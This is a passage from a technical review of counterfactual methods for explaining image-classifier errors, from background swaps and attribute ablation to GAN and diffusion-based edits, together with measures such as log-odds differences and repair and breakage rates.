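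A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, but only 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with backgrounds from random classes. Xiao and colleagues count only the last drop, of six points, as the effect of the background's class. Without the same-class control, they would have compared the random backgrounds with the original photographs and measured an effect of about 20 points. More than two-thirds of those points were lost even when the background's class stayed the same, and may have been lost because of rough edges or because the object's own surroundings were gone.

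For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, because the search covered many backgrounds for each object. Still, some backgrounds misled a network very often, including one from an insect photograph that led it to predict "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

Xiao and colleagues compared the classifier's answers on each original photograph and on a version with a random background. For about 35% of the photographs, the classifier was right on the original and wrong on the new version. Repairing edits, where a wrong answer became right, were much less common, so the background seems to have helped far more often than it misled on ordinary photographs. The exact figures are less reliable, because the researchers gave each object only one new background in this comparison and did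 not correct for the damage done by pasting.

These networks date from 2020 or earlier, but newer models can also do badly on unusual backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer tested whether models could tell landbirds from waterbirds when the birds were pasted onto land or water. On the worst combination of bird and background, CLIP was right 31.5% of the time. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, reached 70.6% when the experimenters told it to ignore the background. It did much worse without that instruction, which suggests that the background caused some of its errors.

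### Parts of objects

Ablating ears or wheels on a large scale requires their outlines in thousands of images. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) collected such outlines in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* for RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes such as dog, deer, ship and truck. Crowd workers recorded which of 18 attributes each image had, including wings, horns, wheels, a mane, floppy ears and text. They then outlined each attribute. The dataset also includes an outline of the whole object.

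Moayeri and colleagues first used the outlines of the whole objects for a noise test. They added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths, and measured how often each classifier was still right. Unlike a fill, the noise leaves the original content partly visible. They summarised the results as relative foreground sensitivity:

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

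Here $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{fg}$ the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, which allows comparison between classifiers with different tolerance for noise. Accuracies of 80% and 60% give a score of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. Accuracies of 95% and 90% give 0.05/0.15, which is also about 0.33, because the largest possible gap is smaller when the average accuracy is close to 100%.

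ResNets trained to resist small harmful changes had the lowest scores, much lower than ordinary ResNets. This matters for the attribute lists that Singla and Feizi took from such a "robust" network, because it may rely on backgrounds more than the classifier under investigation does. The class of the object mattered as well. Several networks were often more sensitive to noise around a ship than to noise on the ship itself. (Saliency maps did not show the large differences between networks.)

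Moayeri and colleagues then painted individual attributes grey. They left out the seven that describe the whole object, such as "metallic" and "hairy", because painting those grey would have removed the object. For most combinations of attribute and network, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The ResNet versions of CLIP lost the most, about 3.5 points on average. Yet a linear classifier that received only the list of attributes was right 93.3% of the time. Moayeri and colleagues concluded that the networks do not rely much on the attributes people find informative.

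That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The linear classifier had all 18 attributes at once, while the experiment removed them one at a time, and a dog without visible ears still has a snout and a tail. The grey patches also kept the outlines of what they covered. Finally, accuracy doesn't measure confidence, and the ten classes are so different that a network could become much less confident without changing its answer.

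Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the causes of errors. If painting the ears grey changes 3% of the classifier's answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one percentage point, and the ears look almost irrelevant. An investigator who wants to explain errors needs to examine the corrected 2% separately.

### Concepts that a model names and removes

RIVAL10 depends on outlines drawn by people and on a fixed list of attributes. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automated both steps. Their method needs only the classifier's output scores, so it also works on classifiers whose internal workings are hidden:

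1. Run the classifier on an image and record the predicted class and its score.
2. Ask Gemma 3, a multimodal language model, to name the concepts in the image.
3. Have the segmentation model SAM 3 outline each concept, and discard any that it cannot find.
4. Remove one concept at a time and fill the hole with LaMa, an inpainting model.
5. Run the classifier on each edited image and subtract the new score for the predicted class from the original one.

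The result is the effect as Wang and Lu define it, except that it uses the classifier's confidence instead of the logit.

Russo and colleagues tested the method on Broden, a collection of photographs with outlines of objects, parts and materials. They compared it with CE-FAM, an earlier method that uses the network's internal activity to locate concepts, and used the same procedure to remove the regions each method found. The table gives the fall in confidence as a percentage of the original confidence, first averaged over all the concepts in an image and then for the concept whose removal lowered confidence the most.

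| Classifier | Average drop, CE-FAM | Average drop, OCCAM | Largest drop, CE-FAM | Largest drop, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.18 | 47.19 | 84.14 | 93.89 |
| ResNet18 | 49.12 | 51.82 | 87.78 | 95.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.20 | 49.66 | 87.04 | 96.24 |

OCCAM also found at least one usable concept in 99.6% of the images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM. So it is better at finding regions whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence.

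But many of these regions are the object itself. In one example, the concepts for a photograph of a macaw were "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw". OCCAM also pools its results over many images, and a language model then writes a report on each class. The report on macaws listed "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage" as the concepts with the largest drops. Four of these are names for the whole bird, and plumage covers most of it, so it is to be expected that a classifier stops answering "macaw" when they are removed.

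The report also suggested that the classifier does not mainly use the beak or the eyes, because removing them had little effect. This does not follow, since the classifier could still have used the rest of the bird.

The same problem affects a test on CLIP and similar models. Removing one influential concept lowered the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 69% to 23%, and removing three lowered it to 7%. Russo and colleagues adjusted the ranking of concepts for size so that large regions would not automatically come first. Even so, one of the top concepts for "volleyball" was "youth", which seems hard to remove from a photograph without removing the young person.

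The averages in the table are also somewhat inflated, because they count any rise in confidence as zero. If removals pushed the confidence up and down at random, the average would still show a drop. A random-region control would reveal this, but Russo and colleagues instead computed the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ overall, between the original and edited images. The distance was only 0.76 on Broden, and they concluded that the inpainting had not caused the drops. But two collections can be very similar overall even if the fills in some images mislead the classifier.

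OCCAM's scores therefore measure how much a classifier relies on each concept, and much of that reliance is on the object, as it should be. The scores alone do not explain errors. If a classifier labels a husky "wolf", removing the dog will probably lower the "wolf" score more than removing the snow does, but it will not make "husky" the right answer, because the picture no longer contains a husky. To use the method on errors, an investigator would have to start from misclassified images, exclude concepts that cover the whole object, and check whether the correct class ranks first after each removal.

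## Changing an attribute that has no region of its own

To find out whether dusk made a classifier call a husky a wolf, an investigator would have to show it the same husky at noon. Dusk can't be cut out of the photograph, because it affects the colour of every pixel. Age, weather and pose raise the same problem. An older face has different skin, hair and contours, and a dog seen from behind shows parts missing from the original photograph. A coat can be outlined, but painting it a flat grey would erase most of the dog along with the colour. In all these cases a generative model has to redraw the picture, changing the attribute and keeping everything else as close to the original as it can.

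### How generative models edit a picture

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other: a generator that turns a list of numbers into an image, and a discriminator that learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. The possible lists make up the GAN's latent space, in which nearby points give similar images. In StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, many of the numbers inside the generator each control a single visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils. Changing one of these "style coordinates" changes that property and leaves most of the image alone. Editing an existing photograph also requires an encoder, a network that finds numbers from which the generator can reproduce the photograph. The reproduction is never exact, so it is fairer to compare the edited image with the unedited reproduction than with the photograph.

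A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its developers mix random noise into training images and train a network to predict that noise, usually with a text description of the image as a guide. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the noisy image at step *t* as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

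where $x_0$ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* grows. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. To edit a photograph, one can add enough noise to hide the details but not the layout, then have the model remove it under a new description. More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original. Alternatively, one can work out which noise would have led the model to this photograph, and start again from there with a slightly different description.

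### Attributes found inside a GAN

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, used style coordinates to find attributes that nobody had named in advance. An ordinary GAN may not draw the details that a particular classifier uses. When they trained one on photographs of the retina, for example, it generated only healthy eyes. Their system, StylEx, therefore trains a new GAN for each classifier. The generator receives the classifier's output for a photograph together with the encoder's numbers, and the training adds a penalty if the classifier responds differently to the reproduction:

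$$L_{cls} = D_{KL}\left[\,C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\,\right]$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *x′* is the reproduction and *C* is the classifier's output. $D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. A reproduction that looks realistic but omits the signs of disease now incurs a penalty.

A search procedure then looks for the coordinates that move the classifier towards a chosen class, such as "cat":

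1. Take a set of images that the classifier did not label "cat".
2. In each image, raise and lower every style coordinate in turn, and record how much the "cat" logit changes.
3. Discard coordinates that raise the logit in both directions, and pick the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Set aside the images in which this one change had a large effect, and repeat the search on the rest.

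The resulting coordinates have no names, so people have to look at the edited pictures and say what changed. They could usually do this. When Lang and colleagues asked people to describe the top coordinate for a classifier of perceived age, everyone used the word "glasses". In another test, people saw animations of two coordinates and matched a third animation to one of them. They were right 93% of the time for the cat and dog classifier and 98% for the age classifier.

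Lang and colleagues also counted how often altering up to ten of these attributes changed the label. For perceived age, the label changed in 93.9% of 1,000 images, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary GAN. Training the GAN on the classifier mattered more where the classes differ in small details. It raised the share from 58.2% to 91.2% for healthy and sick leaves, and from 0% to 100% for retinas. For cats and dogs, only 25.0% of labels changed, presumably because the two animals differ in too many ways. It took 40 attributes to change 94% of those labels.

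These label changes explain the classifier's behaviour more than its errors. All the classifiers were at least 95% accurate, so most of the original labels were correct. Some of the new labels may have been correct too, since a healthy leaf with disease spots painted on it looks like a sick leaf. Something other than the visible change may also have caused the new labels. The penalty rewards the generator for anything that reproduces the classifier's output, which could include faint patterns that people don't notice. In tests, people could see and name a change, but that doesn't rule out an effect from patterns they missed.

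Explaining a particular error requires ranking the attributes by their effect on that image. Lang and colleagues show one face for which the five most influential attributes differed from those with the largest average effect.

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from the user's words, so nobody has to name a coordinate afterwards. Its system, ZOOM, uses CLIP to turn "a face with eyeglasses" and "a face" into lists of numbers, then subtracts the second from the first. The difference represents eyeglasses. ZOOM translates this difference into style coordinates using an earlier method, which changed each coordinate in turn and recorded how CLIP's numbers for the picture changed. It then ignores coordinates that are only weakly connected to the word. The same GAN works for any classifier of faces, and adding an attribute takes only a new phrase.

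ZOOM then searches for the strength of the edit that changes the classifier's output most. It penalises changes to the overall structure of the picture and to the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. Without the latter penalty, the easiest way to change the output of an eyeglasses classifier would be to remove the glasses. The sensitivity to attribute *i* is the average change in probability:

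$$h_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|f(x)-f(\hat x_i)|\,\right]$$

where *x* is a generated image and $\hat x_i$ the version with attribute *i* changed as effectively as possible.

To test the scores, Luo and colleagues deliberately made several classifiers depend on a chosen attribute. They trained one, which judged whether a face was young, on 10,000 young faces with a fringe, 10,000 older faces without one, and only 100 of each of the other two combinations. ZOOM gave the fringe the highest sensitivity, and it also ranked the chosen attribute first for the other classifiers. A GAN trained on labelled attributes gave similar results, but with lower scores for the other attributes. Luo and colleagues think this GAN separates attributes better. If so, some of the sensitivity that ZOOM reports for one attribute is due to another.

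The scores are better for ranking attributes than for deciding whether one matters at all. Because the search picks the most effective strength and the formula ignores the direction of the change, almost any attribute will score above zero. The results also depend on which words are on the list. With five attributes to combine, ZOOM changed the label of a perceived-age classifier in 62% of cases. Adding beards, smiles and lipstick raised this to 91%.

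Luo and colleagues also used the edited images as extra training data. After 25 steps of the search, the original perceived-age classifier kept its label on 19.5% of the edited images, and the retrained version kept it on 97.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose only from 86.10% to 86.29%, so retraining made the classifier more resistant to ZOOM's edits but corrected very few of its errors on photographs.

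ZOOM also edits only pictures that its GAN has generated, so it cannot be used to find out why a real photograph was misclassified. Both systems need a GAN trained on the kind of subject in the picture, and one trained on faces cannot redraw a husky in the snow.

### Edits described in words

Large diffusion models can draw almost anything, which makes it possible to edit ordinary photographs of many kinds. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, built a system that writes its own edits:

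1. A captioning model describes the photograph in a sentence.
2. A language model changes one element of the caption. This can be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (a photo becomes a painting, for example).
3. A filter discards any change that is too close in meaning to the photograph's label, so that the label should still apply.
4. Stable Diffusion, a text-guided diffusion model, redraws the photograph to match the new caption. It starts from the noise that reproduces the original and reuses its record of which word belongs to which part of the picture.
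5. CLIP checks that the picture has changed in the same way as the caption.

Prabhu and colleagues tried this on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context, such as "dog sled" and "seat belt". As a control, they had the diffusion model reproduce each photograph without changing the caption. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

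| Classifier | Original | Reproduced | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 74.01 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 79.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 85.24 | 81.18 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 48.27 |

Reproducing the photographs with the diffusion model did almost no harm, so the model does not seem to leave traces that by themselves confuse the classifiers. However, this control covers only pictures in which nothing had to change. Larger edits give the model more freedom and may do damage that plain reproduction does not, so a control edit of similar size would be a better comparison.

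Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the edits rather than the classifiers. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. The remaining 5% is almost as large as the drops in accuracy. One edit to an image labelled "space bar" turned the typewriter into a stapler. Another replaced the huskies pulling a sled with schnauzers, and the ResNet-50's answer changed from "dog sled" to "standard schnauzer". Prabhu and colleagues see this as reliance on the breed of dog, which seems likely, since sled dogs in photographs are rarely schnauzers. But the edited image does show schnauzers, so the new answer isn't exactly wrong.

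Prabhu and colleagues compared the kinds of edit by how far each moved the probability of the correct class, in either direction. Background changes had the largest effect, followed by changes in the type of picture. The human raters also gave background edits the lowest score for success, 3.3 out of 5, partly because the editor sometimes changed the wrong region. Some of the large effect of background edits may therefore come from accidental changes to the object. Grouping similar edits within a class gave more specific results. Turning the car into a bus moved the probability of "seat belt" by an average of 31 percentage points, even though the vehicle was barely visible, and changing the colour of the surroundings moved the probability of "howler monkey" by 40.

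In one LANCE example, an edit corrects an error. Given a photograph of a boy hanging from a metal bar in a snowy playground, a ResNet-50 gave "ski" the highest probability, 23%, and ranked "horizontal bar" third with 14%. When the editor removed the snow, "horizontal bar" came first with 68%. This suggests that the snow caused the error, although the editor may also have made the bar easier to recognise. LANCE was designed to find edits that cause errors, and it measures the size of a change in probability but not its direction, so corrections like this one do not stand out in its results. To find them, an investigator could run LANCE only on misclassified photographs and keep the edits that correct the prediction.

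The captions limit what LANCE can test. If the caption does not mention the snow, the language model cannot edit that detail, though it might still happen to propose a different background. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025) describes DiffEx, a system that draws up a longer list of attributes. A vision-language model takes sample images from a domain, such as birds, and arranges possible attributes in a hierarchy. For example, "beak" leads to "beak shape", which leads to "hooked", "curved" and so on.

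Testing every entry on every image would take a lot of computation, so DiffEx uses a beam search, which follows only the most promising branches. It first tests the general attributes by editing a set of images and measuring the effect on the classifier. It keeps up to a fixed number of attributes whose effects exceed a threshold, choosing those with the largest effects. It then tests more specific versions of these attributes, and keeps a specific attribute only if it has a larger effect than the general one above it. The search can miss important specific attributes, because if "beard" has little effect in general, DiffEx won't test any particular style of beard.

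The measure of the effect changed between versions of the paper. With $C(x_i)$ as the logit for the original image and $C(x_i')$ as the logit for the edited one, the published version uses the difference between two averages:

$$I = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C(x_i') - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i C(x_i)\right|$$

The formula in the 2024 preprint averages the absolute differences for individual images, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |C(x_i')-C(x_i)|$. If an edit raises the logit by 2 in half of the images and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the published score is 0 and the preprint's is 2. The preprint's version is therefore safer for finding the cause of errors.

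DiffEx found that a collar made a classifier of cats and dogs much more likely to predict "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that collars were more common on dogs than on cats in the training photographs. A collar is a spurious attribute, so it is a good candidate explanation for why the classifier mistakes some cats for dogs. One could test this by removing the collars from the photographs of those cats. For a classifier of perceived age, eyeglasses lowered the score for "young", while make-up and hairbands raised it. A Balbo beard (a moustache and a separate chin beard) added more to the perceived age than a full beard did.

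Kazimi and colleagues compared DiffEx with StylEx by showing 35 people edited pictures of birds and asking which of four attributes explained the edit. People chose correctly 88.4% of the time with DiffEx and 76.5% with StylEx. The comparison is unfair, though, because the people who saw DiffEx's pictures also saw the name of the attribute. Even with the name, they chose wrongly in over a tenth of cases. Another 50 people rated how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, averaging only 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces.

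### Strengthening an edit step by step

An edit that turns a light dog black in one go shows only the start and the end. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, darken the dog gradually and record the classifier's output at each step. They use a diffusion model that follows written instructions such as "change the fur color to black", and control the strength of the edit with a technique called classifier-free guidance:

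$$\bar e(z_t, c_T) = e(z_t, \varnothing) + s_T\left(e(z_t, c_T) - e(z_t, \varnothing)\right)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image in compressed form, $c_T$ is the instruction, and *e* is the noise that the network predicts with the instruction or without it (∅). The difference between the two predictions is the instruction's effect, which the guidance scale $s_T$ multiplies. At 0 the instruction has no effect, at 1 the model makes its normal prediction, and higher values exaggerate the change. A second scale, which Penzel and Denzler keep fixed, controls how closely the result resembles the original photograph.

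They summarise the classifier's response with the "expected property gradient magnitude":

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\nabla_X F(I_X)|\,\right] \approx \frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}|\nabla_x F(I_x)|$$

*X* is the attribute, $\mathcal X$ the set of strengths tested, $I_x$ the image at strength *x*, and *F* the classifier's output. The gradient is the change in output per step, estimated from neighbouring images. A score of 0.01 means the output moves by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two images, the score is the absolute difference between the two outputs, which is closely related to the causal concept effect that Goyal and colleagues defined.

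The intermediate steps matter when an effect reverses. Penzel and Denzler imagine turning a young person's brown hair grey and then white. An age classifier might predict "old" for grey hair but "young" again for white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would suggest that hair colour has no effect.

Penzel and Denzler tested the method on three classifiers of cats and dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs. To make the other two depend on fur color, one was trained on dark cats and light dogs, and the other on dark dogs and light cats. The classifier trained on dark cats and light dogs depended strongly on fur color. It was right on 93.9% of new photographs with the same pattern but only 45.8% of those with the opposite pattern. Penzel and Denzler then took a photograph of a light-furred dog and gradually darkened either its fur or the background.

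| Classifier | Score for fur | Label changed by fur | Score for background | Label changed by background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Dark dogs, light cats | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

Fur affected all three classifiers far more than the background did. The unbiased classifier scored almost as high for fur as the biased ones, even though it answered "dog" throughout. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that all three had nearly the same problem.

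The score counts all movement in the probability of "cat", including changes that later reverse. This may be why the unbiased classifier scored nearly as high as the biased ones. The experiment used about 90 steps, according to a 2025 preprint of the paper. A steady climb from 0 to 1 over 90 steps gives a score of about 0.011, almost exactly what the biased classifiers got. The unbiased classifier's score of 0.0099 means that its probability moved by about 0.9 in total. Since that probability never passed 0.5, it must have gone up and down along the way.

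The score also does not distinguish causing an error from correcting one, so one has to look at the labels as well. Both biased classifiers changed their predictions with fur colour. The one trained on dark cats classified the light dog correctly at first but misclassified it as the fur darkened. The one trained on dark dogs initially classified the light dog as a cat and changed to "dog", so the same edit corrected its error.

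Averaging over many images separated the classifiers better. When Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur in all the test photographs of dark cats, the unbiased classifier scored 0.0015 on average, compared with 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones. Averaging is useful for measuring a classifier's general reliance on an attribute, but it is not possible when investigating a single misclassified photograph.

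Random fluctuations can also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the classifier's outputs 10,000 times and recompute the score each time. If the order of the steps doesn't matter, the real score should be similar to the shuffled ones. If the output changes smoothly with the strength of the edit, neighbouring outputs are similar, so the real score is usually lower than the shuffled scores. They call the result significant if a score this unusual would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

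Every result in the table passed this test, including the background score of 0.00006. A significant result therefore shows only that the output depends on the strength of the edit, however slightly. It doesn't show that the named attribute is responsible. If stronger edits also blur the picture, for example, the classifier may be responding to the blur, and the result would still be significant.

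The method also works without a generative model, which helps with pose and lighting. To study pose, Penzel and Denzler put a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed them from all sides. CLIP matched the toys to the right names best when they stood sideways, and worst when they faced towards or away from the camera. These photographs have no editing errors because nothing in them is generated, but taking them requires the object itself. For lighting, their image editor sometimes changed the animal instead of the background, so for some photographs they darkened or brightened the pixels near the edges. This edit is easy to check but imperfect, because an animal that fills the frame changes too.

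In the skin-lesion test, coloured patches, which are common in photographs of harmless moles, were blended into photographs of melanoma. A ResNet18 trained on moles with patches changed its prediction from melanoma to harmless. Its score was 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 for one whose skin-lesion training images had no patches. Both the size of the score and the change of label correctly showed that the first model relied on patches.

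A result may also hold for only one version of a classifier. Penzel and Denzler turned the hair grey in a photograph of a young person and repeated the test after every round of training. The score rose and fell sharply, even late in training, although the two networks they examined most closely labelled the original photograph correctly every time. Explaining an error therefore requires the exact version of the classifier that made it.

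### Smallest edits and named switches

Penzel and Denzler's method can test only attributes that someone has thought of. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, search directly for the smallest edit that changes the label, without a list of attributes. But the smallest edit is usually invisible. Tiny changes to many pixels can make a classifier give almost any answer, while a person sees no change or only noise.

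Their method, ACE, avoids this with a diffusion model. It adds a little noise to the picture and removes it again before the classifier sees it, which wipes out very fine patterns. The search then has to find changes that survive this filter. It minimises

$$L_{class}(F_\tau(x'); y') + \lambda_d\, d(x', x)$$

where *x* is the original, *x′* the edited picture, *y′* the label that the search aims for, and $F_\tau$ the filter. The first term is small when the classifier gives the label *y′*, and the second grows with the distance between the two pictures. After the search, ACE marks the regions that changed most and restores the rest of the original around them. It changed the label in at least 95% of cases on all the datasets, which included faces and traffic scenes.

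For errors, setting *y′* to the correct label would produce a repairing edit, so ACE could reveal a cause that nobody had listed. But ACE returns only a picture, and the viewer has to work out what changed. With faces this can be ambiguous even when the edit is small. According to a network that recognises facial attributes, ACE changed about three attributes on average, for both a smile classifier and an age classifier. The viewer would have to change each attribute separately to find out which was responsible. ACE also needs access to the classifier's internal gradients, whereas DiffEx and the graded edits need only its outputs.

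Oueslati and colleagues take the opposite approach in C-VCE, a diffusion model with named concepts built in. A layer in the middle of its network estimates whether each concept, such as "smiling" or "young", is present in the picture. The user can overrule an estimate, for example by switching "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the model then removes the noise as if the person were smiling. A mask confines the change to the relevant regions. The user therefore knows from the start what the edit is supposed to change, but can edit only the concepts in the model's training labels.

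In photographs of celebrities, adding a smile succeeded in 97.9% of cases, as measured by a separate classifier. L-DVCE, an older method that steers the diffusion model with a classifier, succeeded in 99.8%, but it changed the pixels more and sometimes gave people glowing teeth. These figures measure only whether the edit succeeded. Finding out whether another classifier relies on smiles would still require running that classifier on the edited photographs.

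C-VCE succeeded in adding beards to women in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for L-DVCE, though the facial hair L-DVCE added was unconvincing. Oueslati and colleagues consider C-VCE's low rate a strength, because bearded women are very rare in the training photographs and the model avoids implausible pictures. But it is a serious weakness for explaining errors, because classifiers often fail on unusual combinations, and an editor that doesn't produce them can't be used to test them. An investigator may also wrongly conclude that beards don't matter, because the classifier's output will hardly change if the beard never appears.

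## Measuring the effect and tying it to a particular error

The investigator compares the classifier's class scores for the edited image with those for the original. There are several ways to measure the difference, and an edit can have a large effect by one and almost none by another.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky on snow "wolf". An investigator uses the same software to make two edited versions, one that replaces the snow with grass and a control that redraws it as different snow.

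| Version | Wolf | Husky | Log-odds of wolf over husky | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.030 | |
| Snow replaced by grass | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.773 | 1.803 |
| Snow redrawn as snow | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.725 | 0.305 |

The log-odds compare the wrong class with the right one:

$$\ln\frac{p_{wolf}}{p_{husky}} = z_{wolf}-z_{husky}$$

The log-odds of "wolf" against "husky" are positive when "wolf" is more probable and negative when "husky" is. They equal the difference between the two logits, because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other.

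The log-odds fall by 1.80 with grass and by 0.30 with the control. The control picture still has snow, so redrawing alone seems to account for about 0.30 of the fall with grass, and removing the snow for the other 1.50. Subtracting one fall from the other cancels out the original picture, so comparing the two edited pictures directly gives the same result. Since $e^{1.5}$ is about 4.5, having snow instead of grass multiplies the odds of "wolf" against "husky" by about 4.5. The subtraction assumes that redrawing lowers the log-odds equally in both edits, which is not always true.

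The grass edit also changes the label to "husky", while the control leaves it at "wolf". The grass edit is therefore a repairing edit, and redrawing alone doesn't explain the repair.

### When each measure misleads

The change in probability is the easiest measure to understand. The probability of "wolf" falls by 0.40 with grass and by 0.06 with the control. But the same change in log-odds can produce very different changes in probability. If the classifier had given "wolf" 0.99 and "husky" 0.01, a fall of 1.50 in the log-odds would have lowered the probability of "wolf" by only about three percentage points. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of a language model, gives a more extreme example, in which raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in the logit. An average of probability changes therefore mostly reflects the images on which the classifier was unsure.

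Log-odds avoid this problem, but there are two kinds. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, removed patches from photographs and measured the change in

$$\log_2\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

which compares class *c* with all the other classes together. In one photograph of a cockatoo, parts of the bird's body counted as evidence against "cockatoo". Zintgraf and colleagues think this was because the classifier took them as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf". A measure that pools all the other classes cannot reveal this by itself. To explain an error, it is usually better to compare the wrong class with the right one, because the question is why the classifier chose "wolf" over "husky".

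Comparing two classes has its own weakness, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes for experiments that replace activity inside language models. Any change that damages the model's processing indiscriminately tends to even out the probabilities. The wrong answer starts with a high probability, so it loses the most, and the right answer seems to gain. If an edit ruined the husky photograph so badly that every class got the same probability, the log-odds would fall from 1.03 to 0, which is more than half the fall that the grass produced. Such damage cannot push the log-odds below zero, though, or raise the probability of "husky" from 0.25 to 0.65, so it helps to look at both probabilities as well as their ratio.

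An edit can also make a third class the top prediction. If an edit left "wolf" at 0.02 and "husky" at 0.08 but raised "dog sled" to 0.85, the log-odds of "wolf" over "husky" would be −1.39, lower than with grass, but the label would still be wrong.

Label flips detect that case, but they miss any shift that doesn't cross the threshold. An edit that leaves "wolf" at 0.48 and "husky" at 0.47 lowers the log-odds by about 1.01 without changing the label. A second, much weaker edit could then change the label and be credited with the whole effect. Shapley values are one way to divide the credit among several attributes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for finding possible causes and consider label-based measures better suited to confirming them. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

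Some measures count how often an edit flips the prediction but not whether the new label is correct. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) measures how consistent predictions are between original faces and versions edited to change the person's apparent sex. The researchers made 720 such pairs from one collection and 632 from another, and filtered them for unwanted changes. Consistency is a reasonable measure of fairness, but explaining an error also requires knowing whether the flip corrected it.

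### Repairs and breakages

Two rates summarise an edit's effect on correctness over many images:

$$\text{repair rate}=\frac{\text{images that go from wrong to right}}{\text{images that were wrong}}$$

$$\text{breakage rate}=\frac{\text{images that go from right to wrong}}{\text{images that were right}}$$

An edit that changes a husky's label from "wolf" to "malamute" is not a repair, because the new label is wrong too.

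Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 photographs of huskies on snow. Replacing the snow with grass repairs 40 of the 100 errors and breaks 45 of the 900 correct answers. The repair rate is 40% and the breakage rate is 5%, but accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.5%, so the change in accuracy alone doesn't reveal the repairs. Someone who looked only at the repairs might remove snow from every photograph and make the results slightly worse.

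The repair rate needs a control as well. In many misclassified images, the wrong class scored only slightly higher than the right one, so almost any change to the image will correct some of these errors. If redrawing the snow as snow also repairs 10 of the 100 errors, only about 30 percentage points of the repair rate are due to the snow.

Medical statistics has similar measures. *Beyond Conditional Average Effects* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) discusses the "treatment benefit rate", the share of patients who would do badly without a treatment and well with it, and the "treatment harm rate", the share for whom the reverse is true. These are shares of all patients, so the corresponding figures for the huskies would be 4% and 4.5%. A doctor can never observe the same patient with and without the treatment, so estimating these rates takes extra assumptions. But an investigator can run a classifier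 on both versions of a photograph and count the cases of each kind, although making the second version is hard.

The repair rate also measures how often an attribute is necessary for an error. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses the closely related "probability of sufficiency", which is the probability that setting an attribute to some value would produce a certain label, in cases that have neither that value nor that label. For huskies on snow labelled "wolf", the probability that removing the snow would produce the label "husky" is the same as the repair rate for these images. Bjøru and colleagues calculate such probabilities from a causal model of how the attributes influence one another, so their results depend on that model too.

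### The average effect

Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect extends the comparison from one image to many. It is the average output when someone puts the attribute into the images, minus the average when someone takes it out. If *f* is the classifier's output and *A* the attribute, comparing images that happen to have the attribute with images that happen not to gives the same formula without the *do*:

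$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid A=0]$$

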